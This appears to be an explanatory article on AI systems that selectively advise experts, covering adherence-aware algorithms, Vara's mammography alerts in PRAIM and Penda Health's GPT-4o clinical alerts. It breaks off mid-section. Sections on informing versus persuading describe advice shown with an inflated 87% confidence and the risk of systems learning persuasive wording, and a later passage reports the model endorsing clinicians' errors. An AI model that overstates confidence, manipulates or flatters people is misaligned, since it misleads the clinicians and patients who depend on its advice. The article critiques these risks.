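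The 2024 paper includes a simulated doctor who diagnoses heart disease correctly in 90% of men but only 60% of women, and is 97.5% confident in every diagnosis. When interruptions were penalized a tenth as much as errors, TeamRules gave 65% of its advice on women, although most patients were men. The doctor was nearly twice as likely to accept its advice about women as advice from a model trained only for accuracy. However, the simulation assumed that acceptance rises with the confidence displayed, so it can't show whether a real overconfident doctor would accept advice as readily.

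### Advice over a sequence of decisions

These methods treat each case separately, but some decisions affect the ones that follow. A navigation system might find a fast route that works only if the driver makes every turn. If the driver often ignores instructions, a slower route that is easier to rejoin may be better advice. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for such sequences. It estimates the person's adherence level, the probability that they follow a given piece of advice in a given situation. The method can also give no advice, in which case the person acts as usual.

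If the system already has a model of the task and the person's habits, it only has to learn how likely the person is to follow its advice. It starts by assuming that the person will follow all of it and lowers its estimates when the person ignores advice. A second algorithm also learns the task and the person's habits from scratch.

To prevent constant interruptions, the designer can apply a penalty for each piece of advice. Chen and colleagues proved that the best policy under this penalty gives advice only if advising now and advising well afterwards is better than giving no further advice by at least the size of the penalty. A designer who finds it hard to choose a penalty can instead limit the average amount of advice, for example to three pieces per session.

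Chen and colleagues tested the method only on simulated players, in a driving game and a version of *Flappy Bird*, where the player steers a bird past walls and collects stars. One simulated player chased stars and the other avoided walls. The system rarely advised the star-chaser where there were many stars and few walls, or the wall-avoider where there were many walls and few stars. This is sensible, but the simulated players' adherence stayed the same however much advice they received.

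Real people's adherence may change over time. In the personal finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, self-rated experts who received advice on every decision became less likely to accept it as the experiment went on, although the advice was always sound. The decline was smaller when the system sometimes withheld advice. But the quantity of advice may not fully explain this difference. When the system withheld advice from one group, it recommended that the other group switch to a particular good option, even if they had already chosen an equally good one. Some people may have lost patience with these pointless corrections.

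If advice makes people less receptive later, a system deciding whether to interrupt should account for the future advice they will ignore as a result. *When not to help* (2025) proposes a model in which advice is always correct but helps only while the person is paying attention. The system advises or stays silent depending on how difficult the decision is and whether the person is still listening.

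### Informing or persuading

A system that predicts when people will accept its advice could learn to persuade them instead of informing them. In the inequality above, raising a increases the benefit whenever correct advice is valuable enough to outweigh the risk of changing a right answer to a wrong one. A system that could choose its own wording would therefore do better by its own measure if it used wording that people find harder to refuse. When the system's estimates are wrong, the person's refusal may be the only thing that prevents a mistake.

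Noti and Chen discuss the risk that such systems could push people toward bad decisions. To address it, they keep the risk algorithm separate from the advising policy. The algorithm is trained only for accuracy, so its training doesn't reward distorting an estimate to influence someone. The policy also doesn't predict whether people will accept the advice. This design protects the algorithm's estimates, but not the choice of when to show them. If the policy showed advice mainly when the algorithm's estimate was lower than the person's, it would push people's estimates down even though none of the advice was distorted.

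Chen and colleagues say that their method is meant only to improve the result, not to change how people behave, and their mathematics treats people's habits as fixed. But in Noti and Chen's experiment, people who saw constant advice almost stopped giving estimates of 0%, so advice can change habits without anyone intending it.

The objection applies most directly to TeamRules, which is designed to look for advice that an expert will find convincing. Wolczynski and colleagues require the system to show how often the rule behind the advice was right in the training data, rather than a made-up confidence level. But that figure includes cases where the expert already agreed with the rule, and the advice matters only when the expert disagrees.

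In one simulation of TeamRules, missing heart disease counted as three times worse than a false alarm, and interruptions carried no penalty. TeamRules corrected 70% of the simulated expert's missed diagnoses but added enough false alarms to raise total errors by 17.6%. The advice that contradicted the expert was displayed with an average confidence of 87%, but only 35% of it was right.

If missing heart disease is three times as bad as a false alarm, the expert should still accept advice to diagnose it that is right 35% of the time, because the expected gain (0.35 × 3 = 1.05) exceeds the expected loss (0.65). A more informative message would include both that weighting and the fact that patients in such disagreements have about a 35% chance of heart disease, so the expert could question either number. The expert might then accept the advice less often than after seeing "87%", and training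 a system only to maximize its measured value would not favor the more informative message.

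## Alerts after a reader has called a mammogram normal

Vara, a company in Berlin, sells breast screening software with a simpler kind of selective advice, a discrepancy prompt that doesn't estimate how a particular radiologist will respond. When a radiologist calls a mammogram normal but the model rates it highly suspicious, an alert marks the suspicious region. The PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), reports how this worked among 461,818 women in Germany's national screening program.

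### What the radiologist sees

In the German program, two radiologists independently read each woman's four X-ray images. If either finds the examination suspicious, it goes to a consensus conference, where the two readers and at least one head radiologist decide whether to recall the woman for further tests.

Vara's software scores the images before a radiologist opens them. One model, tuned to miss few cancers, picks out normal examinations, and another, tuned to raise few false alarms, triggers the alerts. The shares in this table come from the women in PRAIM whose mammograms were read by at least one radiologist using the software.

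| Model's assessment | Share of examinations | In the worklist | After a normal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently normal | 59.4% | "Normal" tag | Nothing |
| Not confident | 39.1% | No tag | Nothing |
| Highly suspicious | 1.5% | No tag | Alert, with the region marked |

Before recording a reading, radiologists can't tell whether the model classified an examination as highly suspicious or uncertain. If they call a highly suspicious examination normal, an alert appears, and they must either accept it and change the reading or reject it. No alert appears if they call the examination suspicious. Even if they accept an alert, the woman is recalled only if the consensus conference agrees.

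The radiologist's initial reading isn't entirely independent of the model, though, because a missing tag is also informative. In this group, radiologists found cancer in about 1.3 of every 10,000 tagged examinations and 157 of every 10,000 untagged ones. A radiologist who opens an untagged examination therefore has good reason to look carefully before any alert appears.

### The simulation behind the design

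The design comes from *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022), a retrospective study that Vara funded. They called it decision referral because the model refers examinations to a radiologist when its predictions are uncertain. They withheld suspicious predictions at first so that these couldn't bias the radiologist's own reading.

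Their main test used 82,851 past examinations from two screening sites whose images were not used to train the model. They assumed that a radiologist would accept every normal tag and every alert. In the combined settings below, the model tagged 63% of examinations as normal, and only the alert threshold changed.

| Who reads | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% |
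| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Both, fewest alerts | 88.4% | 95.0% |
| Both, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Both, most alerts | 90.6% | 93.7% |

The model was worse than a radiologist overall but better on the examinations where it was confident, so combining the two worked better than using either alone. Normal tags prevent some false alarms but may hide a few cancers. Alerts catch cancers that the reader missed, though they also add some false alarms. With the right thresholds for tags and alerts, sensitivity and specificity both rise.

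The data included only cancers that screening had found, and "sensitivity" means the share of those cancers that a single radiologist flagged. The simulation could therefore show the benefit of an alert for a cancer that one reader missed and the other caught, but not for one that both missed. In a program where two people already read every mammogram, an alert would be most useful for the cancers that both miss.

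The assumption that radiologists accept every alert also ignores how they would actually behave. Leibig and colleagues pointed out that radiologists who corrected the model's mistakes could only improve the results. But radiologists might also reject correct alerts, and only a study in real screening could show how often they accept alerts.

### How PRAIM compared the two groups

PRAIM collected data at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Its 119 radiologists could choose between Vara's viewer and their usual software for each examination. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used Vara's viewer. That group had 260,739 women, and both readers used the viewer for 107,769 of them. The study's other 201,079 women formed the control group.

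This freedom of choice caused a serious imbalance between the groups. Radiologists could see the normal tags in the worklist before they chose a viewer, and some read the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did so because Vara's viewer at first lacked a feature for enlarging all four images together, and because marks made in one viewer didn't display properly in another at the consensus conference. As a result, examinations tagged normal made up 59.4% of the AI group but only 53.3% of the control group.

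Eisemann and colleagues learned of this habit during the study and changed their analysis. For each examination, they estimated the probability that its readers would use the AI viewer, given who the readers were and whether the examination had a normal tag. They then used these probabilities to weight the examinations so that the groups read with and without the AI viewer were balanced. If a pair of radiologists uses the AI viewer for 90 of 100 tagged examinations, each of the 90 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 10 gets 0.9, so each set has a total weight of 9. With an even split, each set would have a total weight of 25. The method therefore gives more weight to examinations by radiologists who often used both viewers.

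These are the weighted results per 1,000 women. DCIS stands for ductal carcinoma in situ.

| | AI group | Control group | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (+5.7% to +30.8%) |
| Invasive cancers | 5.2 | 4.8 | +7.8% (−4.3% to +21.3%) |
| DCIS | 1.4 | 0.8 | +67.6% (+29.6% to +116.8%) |
| Women recalled | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5% to +1.7%) |

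More than half of the additional cancers were DCIS, some of which would never have spread beyond the milk ducts. Finding such cases leads to unnecessary treatment. The increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant by itself, so the benefit to women's health is less certain than the headline figure of 17.6% suggests.

The recall result depends heavily on the weighting. Before weighting, the AI group had the higher recall rate, 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. Eisemann and colleagues tried several other adjustments and got results similar to those of their main analysis. When they replaced the use of AI with a placebo that could have no effect, the estimated difference in cancer detection shrank to 0.8%, as expected.

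But the weights only distinguished tagged examinations from untagged ones. Among the untagged, the model rated 3.7% of the AI group's examinations as highly suspicious and 3.3% of the control group's, so the AI group may have included slightly more women with detectable cancer. Adjusting for who the readers were may have removed some of this raw difference, but random assignment would have avoided the uncertainty.

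Recall results also vary between screening programs. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, reports that recalls fell by a fifth in a Danish program that used AI and rose by 13% in a Spanish one. It attributes such differences to where each program sets its thresholds and how it settles disagreements rather than to the algorithm.

### What followed the alerts

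In the AI group, the model rated 3,959 examinations as highly suspicious. For 1,726 of these, the radiologists using the viewer had already reached the same conclusion, so they saw no alert.

| Stage | Examinations | Share of alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Alert shown | 2,233 | 100% |
| Radiologist accepted it | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled | 541 | 24% |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 | 9% |

Leibig and colleagues assumed in their simulation that radiologists would accept every alert, but in practice radiologists accepted about half. The consensus conference then dismissed about half of those. Of the recalls that remained, 38% led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the AI group.

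The 204 cancers made up 12% of the 1,679 found in the group, and 142 of the 204 were invasive. This is a large share for a prompt that appeared about once in every 165 readings with the viewer. Because the prompt was so rare, radiologists had little reason to develop the alert fatigue that Ancker and colleagues described.

Eisemann and colleagues may overstate the alerts' effect when they write that these cancers would have been missed without them. An alert shows that one radiologist had called the examination normal, but the other may have called it suspicious, which would have sent it to the consensus conference anyway. In Leibig and colleagues' data, a single reader typically missed about one in eight of the cancers that the pair found. PRAIM would need to report the other reader's decision in each of the 204 cases to show how many cancers would have been missed without an alert.

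### Cancers behind rejected alerts

Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and nobody yet knows how many of those rejections were correct. The woman received a normal result and no further tests unless the other reader had found her examination suspicious. Any cancer she had would be found only if it caused symptoms before her next screening (an interval cancer) or if radiologists detected it at that screening, normally two years later. Radiologists dismissed about 12 correct alerts if 1% of these women had cancer, or about 58 if 5% did.

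Cancers often surface after a normal result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German figures from 2011 to 2016 in which screening detected only about 70% of cancers, despite double reading. Some of the rest would have been visible on the earlier mammogram. Vara's *AI-based prevention of interval cancers in a national mammography screening program* summarizes a study of 2,396 German interval cancers. The study counted 374 as missed on the earlier images and found minimal signs of another 468.

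The number of these a model would flag depends on its threshold. In the British data analyzed in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's system flagged 25% of the mammograms that preceded an interval cancer. In 58% of those, it marked the exact spot where the cancer later appeared. In some of the others, the mark was in the wrong place, so a radiologist would have had good reason to reject it. The Norwegian study *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* used a stricter threshold, closer to PRAIM's. The 1% of examinations with the highest scores included 8.1% of those that preceded an interval cancer. Rejected alerts in PRAIM could therefore include some missed cancers, but probably only a small share of the total.

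Eisemann and colleagues planned to examine rejected alerts and interval cancers after two to three years. The University of Lübeck, which ran PRAIM with Vara, gives April 2025 as the end of the study, but the follow-up results have apparently not yet appeared. Those results also matter for judging the recalls. Van Winkel and colleagues, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), warn that findings flagged only by AI may look like false positives at first and prove relevant later.

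The best data on interval cancers come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues' (2026) comparison of the two groups in MASAI, the Swedish randomized trial. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with ordinary double reading. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more. It did so, but it did not establish that AI lowered the rate. This is reassuring about AI-supported screening in general. But MASAI did not wait for a radiologist to record a normal reading before showing the AI's marks, so it can't show whether radiologists reject the right alerts.

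### Time spent on each examination

PRAIM measured reading times only in the AI group. The median was 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds for those on which the model was not confident, and 99 seconds for those it rated highly suspicious.

The reading times can't show how much time the software saved, because there are no control group times to compare them with. Tagged examinations are also easier, and radiologists would probably have read many of them quickly without a tag. The viewer also sped up reading by offering a list of only tagged examinations, one after another. Eye tracking, rather than reading times, would be needed to show which parts of an image a radiologist looked at.

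The alerts themselves took little time. Even if they accounted for the whole difference between 30 and 99 seconds, 2,233 alerts would have taken about 43 hours, or 13 minutes for each cancer diagnosed after an alert. These figures exclude the consensus conferences and the tests for women who turned out not to have cancer.

### Cancers found despite a normal tag

Radiologists sent 8,032 of the AI group's 154,891 tagged examinations to a consensus conference. The conferences recalled 1,905 of the women examined, 20 of whom had cancer. Radiologists were still willing to overrule the tag, although a second reader who used ordinary software and never saw the tag may have found some of the 20 cancers.

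Radiologists in the control group found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the model had tagged as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 in the AI group. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found 36 cancers instead of 20. The tag may have made some radiologists less careful, but the difference could also have arisen if radiologists who noticed something odd on a tagged mammogram switched to their usual viewer to examine it. The numbers are also small and unweighted. Even if the tag caused radiologists to miss 16 cancers, that is far fewer than the 204 diagnosed after alerts.

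### Was it the alert or the tag?

Everyone who used Vara's viewer got both the tag and the alerts, so PRAIM measured only their combined effect. Cancers diagnosed after alerts came to 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, not far below the estimated overall gain of 1.0 per 1,000. This is consistent with alerts producing most of the gain. But the tag could also have helped radiologists find cancers by saving them time on easy examinations and marking out the rest as worth a closer look.

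Alerts led to about 2 additional recalls per 1,000 women, yet the weighted recall rate was 1 per 1,000 lower in the AI group. Something else must have prevented about 3 recalls per 1,000, unless the weighting left some bias. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that radiologists were less likely to recall a woman whose mammogram was tagged normal. They describe this as a possible benefit of automation bias, since most such recalls would have been false alarms. Deferring to the tag would be harmful whenever it was wrong.

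To measure the two effects separately, a trial would have to randomly assign each examination to one of four versions of the software: tag only, alert only, both, or neither.

### Removing the tagged examinations

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the tagged examinations and each had received a normal result. The AI group would still have had 16.7% more cancers detected than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.9% to 29.9%), and its recall rate would have been 15.0% lower (11.2% to 18.6%). Radiologists would have read 56.7% fewer examinations.

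This calculation shows that the human readings of tagged mammograms added little, since they led to the recall of about 95 women for every cancer found. It doesn't isolate the effect of the alert, because the radiologists whose readings it still includes had worked with the tags.

The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as they did before. Removing the tagged ones would raise the rate of detected cancers among the mammograms they read from 6.4 to 15.7 per 1,000, a shift that Verboom and colleagues' uncertainty rule avoids. Radiologists might become more alert when cancer is less rare, or more tired without easy cases in between. The calculation omits any cancer that both the model and the radiologists missed, as does the rest of PRAIM.

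Alexander Katalinic, who led PRAIM, told Inside Precision Medicine that AI should be able to replace at least one of the two readers, though perhaps only for tagged mammograms. In September 2026, Vara received European certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them, while at least one radiologist reads every other examination. Vara says a monitoring system tracks each site's cancer detection and recall rates, among other signals, and returns the site to full human reading if they move outside set limits. The company doesn't expect screening programs to adopt the new mode immediately.

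MedTech Dive notes that Vara funded PRAIM, and Constantin (2026) points out in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that the study tested a different mode from the one now certified. In PRAIM, radiologists could still find cancers in mammograms the model had tagged as normal, and they found 20. In the new mode, the model's normal result is final, so there is no reader to alert.

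## Alerts while a clinician is still documenting the visit

Vara's alert appears after a radiologist has finished reading a mammogram. AI Consult is a discrepancy prompt that can appear several times during one visit, while the patient is still there and the clinician can easily revise a decision. Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built it for its clinical officers. These officers complete a three-year course and an internship, then diagnose and treat patients of all ages, often with nobody more senior to consult.

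### What triggers a check

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), the tool runs a check whenever a clinician types in one of five fields of the electronic record and then clicks elsewhere. The fields hold the patient's main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medications.

The software sends everything the clinician has written so far, without the patient's name or other identifiers, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o is a large language model, so it can read ordinary notes and the clinician doesn't have to fill in a special form. The software also sends standing instructions that describe Penda's clinics, summarize the relevant guidelines and give examples of problems that deserve each of three colors. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action.

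| Color | Meaning | What the clinician sees | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concern | A green tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A ringing bell | Nothing, but can open the advice |
| Red | Serious safety concern | A pop-up | Read and acknowledge it, then change the decision or keep it |

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a clinician who diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anemia. After the AI copilot pointed out the anemia, the clinician added iron deficiency to the diagnosis.

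Penda sets AI Consult's alert threshold in words, without the calibrated probability or numerical threshold used in designs that depend on confidence. To make red alerts rarer, Penda has to rewrite the instructions and examples, then see what happens in real visits.

### From a button to a background check

In the first version, which Penda introduced in February 2024, clinicians had to click a button and choose what kind of feedback they wanted. Korom and colleagues report that clinicians did this in about 60% of visits. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over the first eight months, so the 60% may describe later months. Clinicians often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar. Obong'o and colleagues warn that a tool that gives feedback only on request will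 miss cases where clinicians are overconfident, because those who are sure of a wrong diagnosis have no reason to click the button.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from mid-2024 in which clinicians had asked the first version for advice. In 62% of these visits, the clinician left the notes unchanged after seeing the response. When the original notes contained a risk to the patient, the clinician used the advice to remove or reduce it only 22% of the time. Yet of the 115 responses that included potentially harmful advice, 67 (58%) were reflected in the final notes.

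Clinicians may have followed bad advice more often than good because it took less work, not because they preferred it. When the researchers audited the most serious cases, they found that the model had mostly endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes, so the clinician could "follow" the advice by doing nothing.

In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with the background check, which covers every visit without a request.

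### Timing, thresholds and speed

Penda first considered running the check only when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Running the check as soon as the clinician left a field solved this, but acknowledging a red alert also counted as leaving a field. If an alert about an earlier field appeared while the clinician was typing, acknowledging it made the software check the half-finished note and raise another red alert. Engineers had to stop acknowledgments from triggering checks.

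Some clinicians also wrote up their visits late, so a patient might have collected the medicine before the software could check the prescription. Penda had to coach them to write their notes during the visit.

Penda needed several attempts to set the threshold for a red alert. It continued to use red alerts when vital signs were missing, because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. But it relaxed the standard for medical histories, because acting on every alert would have required too drastic a change in how clinicians wrote them. Early users also received alerts that didn't fit local practice. According to OpenAI, one prompted a clinician for a child's blood pressure, which Penda doesn't routinely measure.

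The first background version showed only red pop-ups. Penda added the yellow bell for problems that mattered but didn't justify an interruption. It added the green tick to show that the check had finished, because clinicians who saw nothing on the screen waited in case an alert was still coming. Clinicians therefore see an all-clear, unlike the radiologists in PRAIM, who saw nothing when the software didn't dispute their reading.

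When Penda gave the tool to dozens of clinicians, their simultaneous requests slowed it so much that advice came too late to use. Penda rewrote the software to bring the average response time below three seconds. It also favored a fast model over slower reasoning models, although the slower models do better on hard medical questions.

### The 2025 quality-improvement study

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics from January 30 to April 18, 2025. Korom and colleagues compared 57 clinicians who saw the alerts with 49 who didn't. They report 39,849 visits in total, but their two groups add up to 39,579, so someone probably swapped two digits. Clinicians had the first month to get used to the tool, and the main results cover visits from March 1 onward.

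For the 49 clinicians without alerts, the software ran in shadow mode, checking their notes and logging its responses without displaying them. The researchers could therefore see which alerts these clinicians would have received and how often they fixed the problem unprompted.

To measure errors, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They didn't know about the tool or which group a visit came from. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The error rates in this table are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

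| | Visits with an error, no alerts | Visits with an error, alerts | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7–18) |

Physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement was only 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because they didn't know which group each visit came from, their disagreement would tend to make a real difference between the groups harder to detect rather than create a false one.

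A more serious concern is that the raters saw only the notes, and the alerts made clinicians write more. By the end of the study, the median clinical note was about 600 characters long with alerts and 490 without. A clinician who asked the right questions but didn't record the answers would look the same as one who never asked, which may be why the ratings for history-taking improved most. This concern applies less to the treatment result because prescriptions are recorded, but the treatment rating also covered advice to patients, which clinicians may not write down.

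OpenAI, which sells the model, paid for the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis and reporting. Several authors worked at OpenAI and others at Penda.

In the study, raters found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the last check of the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. For treatment, the figures were 68%, 54% and 34%. The colors therefore helped predict errors in diagnosis and treatment, but by the raters' standard, about a third of the treatments with a green tick still contained an error. For tests, raters found errors in about 30% of visits whatever the color.

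Clinicians seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which a first draft triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw alerts, but stayed at 45% to 50% in the shadow group. Changes to the instructions can't explain this gap, since the same model checked both groups. Some of the decline could have come from early alerts about the history improving the first draft of the diagnosis, but Korom and colleagues saw the same decline when they looked only at history checks. Clinicians may have become better at medicine or just better at writing what the software looks for. Nobody removed the alerts to see whether the improvement lasted.

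Responding to alerts also took time. Clinicians with alerts spent a median of 16.4 minutes attending to each patient, compared with 13.0 minutes for those without.

### Visits "left in red"

The next check will probably return yellow or green if a clinician fixes the problem behind a red alert, but the last check stays red if the clinician acknowledges the alert and carries on. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red result in at least one category and called it the "left in red" rate. A high rate could mean that clinicians didn't see the alerts, didn't read them or disagreed with them.

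At the start of the rollout, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups. Clinicians who could see the alerts were leaving nearly as many problems unresolved as clinicians who couldn't. Penda reviewed the alerts, found that most were good, and decided the clinicians needed more encouragement. From March, respected colleagues in each clinic explained the tool and gave weekly coaching. Penda also told clinicians their left-in-red rate and which tenth of their peers they fell in, and many were surprised by how they compared.

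The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with alerts and stayed at about 40% in the shadow group. The reduction in treatment errors also grew, from 4% in the first month, a difference that could have been chance, to 13% afterward.

Coaching may not explain all of the improvement. Penda had also been making the tool faster and more reliable, and some red alerts hadn't displayed properly early in the rollout. The clinician at the 10th percentile went from leaving 20% of visits in red to leaving none, but the highest rates rose again toward the end. Because managers watch the rate, clinicians could also lower it by adding a sentence that clears the alert without changing the treatment.

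Staff safety reports from the study include two deaths that Penda thought the alerts might have prevented. One patient was a young adult in the shadow group with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The software logged several red alerts, but the clinician couldn't see them. The other patient was an infant with low oxygen levels, whose clinician did have the tool. Red alerts recommended giving oxygen, but this was early in the first month, and it's unclear whether the clinician saw them.

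### The randomized trial

Some of the same researchers then tested whether the alerts helped patients, in a trial at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025 (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design, analysis or publication.

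The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted, without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with alerts and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were an estimated 23% lower with alerts (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

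The raw and adjusted figures can differ in direction because the share of patients in each group varied greatly between clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with alerts saw 1,088 patients and those without saw 401. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. The example below uses similar patient numbers with invented failure rates.

| | Failures without alerts | Failures with alerts |
|---|---|---|
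| Clinic with sicker patients | 24 of 400 (6%) | 55 of 1,100 (5%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 12 of 600 (2%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 36 of 1,000 (3.6%) | 56 of 1,200 (4.7%) |

The failure rate is one percentage point lower with alerts at each clinic, but higher overall, because most patients in the alert group attend the clinic where failure is more common with or without alerts. Adjusting for the clinic removes this distortion. In the real trial, the adjusted estimate was about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

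The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it depends on a statistical model and a small number of failures. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a report by the US radio network NPR, describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, which could suggest to readers that fewer patients in the alert group had failures. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favored the alerts, but the model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the average for all of them, so the clinics may agree less than this count suggests.

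The results for quality of care were clearer. The panel rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With alerts, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (95% confidence interval 1.28–2.36), 1.68 times as high for the completeness of the notes (1.24–2.27) and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan (1.25–2.34).

Measures of specific actions changed much less. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics when officers had alerts and 79% when they did not, and there was no clear difference in how officers treated malaria, high blood pressure or malnutrition. Some of these comparisons involved only a few dozen patients, so they could have missed real improvements. But spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents per patient it cost to run the model.

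### How clinicians responded to 1,000 red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of them, mostly so in 42.4%, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. It rated the rest neutral. The panel then assessed how far each clinician had followed the advice and whether that response was clinically justified.

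| Clinician's response | Alerts | Responses the panel considered justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 (19.5%) | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 (57.3%) | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 (23.2%) | 18 (8%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 284 (28.4%) |

The panel therefore considered 71.6% of responses unjustified. Fewer than a third of these were outright refusals. In most of the others, the clinician followed only part of the advice, perhaps correcting a dose but not ordering the recommended test. A simple count of clinicians who "respond" to alerts would not show this.

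The panel may have been too harsh. A clinician can have a good reason that isn't in the notes, and physicians who have just read sensible advice may find it hard to see why anyone would ignore it. In the 2025 study, raters who never saw the alerts found no meaningful error in 32% of treatments left in red. The measure and sample were different, but this suggests that more than 8% of refusals may have been reasonable.

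In the trial, Agweyu and colleagues gave officers no extra incentives to use the tool, because they wanted to test it under routine conditions. Penda's earlier experience suggests the lack of incentives probably reduced the tool's effect. GPT-4o is also well behind current models, but 92% of red alerts were already rated as good advice, and a better model could do little about clinicians who didn't act on them.

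### Why patients' outcomes did not clearly improve

The trial was too small to detect the benefit that the earlier study suggested. Agweyu and colleagues chose its size to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 20 to 10 per 1,000 patients. The 2025 study found 13% fewer treatment errors. Even if treatment errors caused every failure, and the alerts prevented dangerous errors as often as harmless ones, that reduction would prevent only 2 or 3 failures per 1,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference.

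Most errors in primary care also cause no harm that a researcher could detect two weeks later. The 2025 raters found treatment errors in about half of visits, but treatment failed for only one in 50 patients in the trial. Alastair Denniston, another of the trial's researchers, notes in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many of these patients have conditions that get better without treatment. For example, prescribing an antibiotic for a cold is an error, but the patient will recover anyway.

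Better care may even lead some patients to return sooner. In the 2025 study, patients who received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care outside Penda than those who received only appropriate medication (7.9% compared with 12.3%). Korom and colleagues suspect that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicine they expect. If a clinician rightly refuses an antibiotic, the patient could return complaining of the same symptoms, which might count as a treatment failure in the trial.

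The difference between the two groups may also have been smaller than intended. Officers with and without alerts worked in the same clinics and could learn from each other. The trial began enrolling patients four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some officers in the control group may have recently spent weeks using the tool. Penda audits its clinicians regularly, which left less room for improvement than at many other clinics.

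Finally, two weeks is too short to see some of the benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda who says the advice is helpful about half the time, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate. She listened to his chest, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect. If she had ignored the alert and the boy's cold had cleared up within 14 days, the trial's follow-up calls might well have recorded the visit as a success.

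## What the absence of a prompt does to vigilance

Without an all-clear like Penda's green tick, a professional sees nothing from the software in most cases. Relaxing when no prompt appears can be reasonable, because a problem is less likely when a good system shows no prompt. But the professional then has to find, unaided, any problem the software has missed.

### How far silence lowers the risk

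Suppose that 100,000 women attend breast screening and 600 of them have cancer, and that the software flags 80% of the cancers and 5% of the healthy women.

| | Women | Cancers | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,450 | 480 | 88 |
| Not flagged | 94,550 | 120 | 1.3 |
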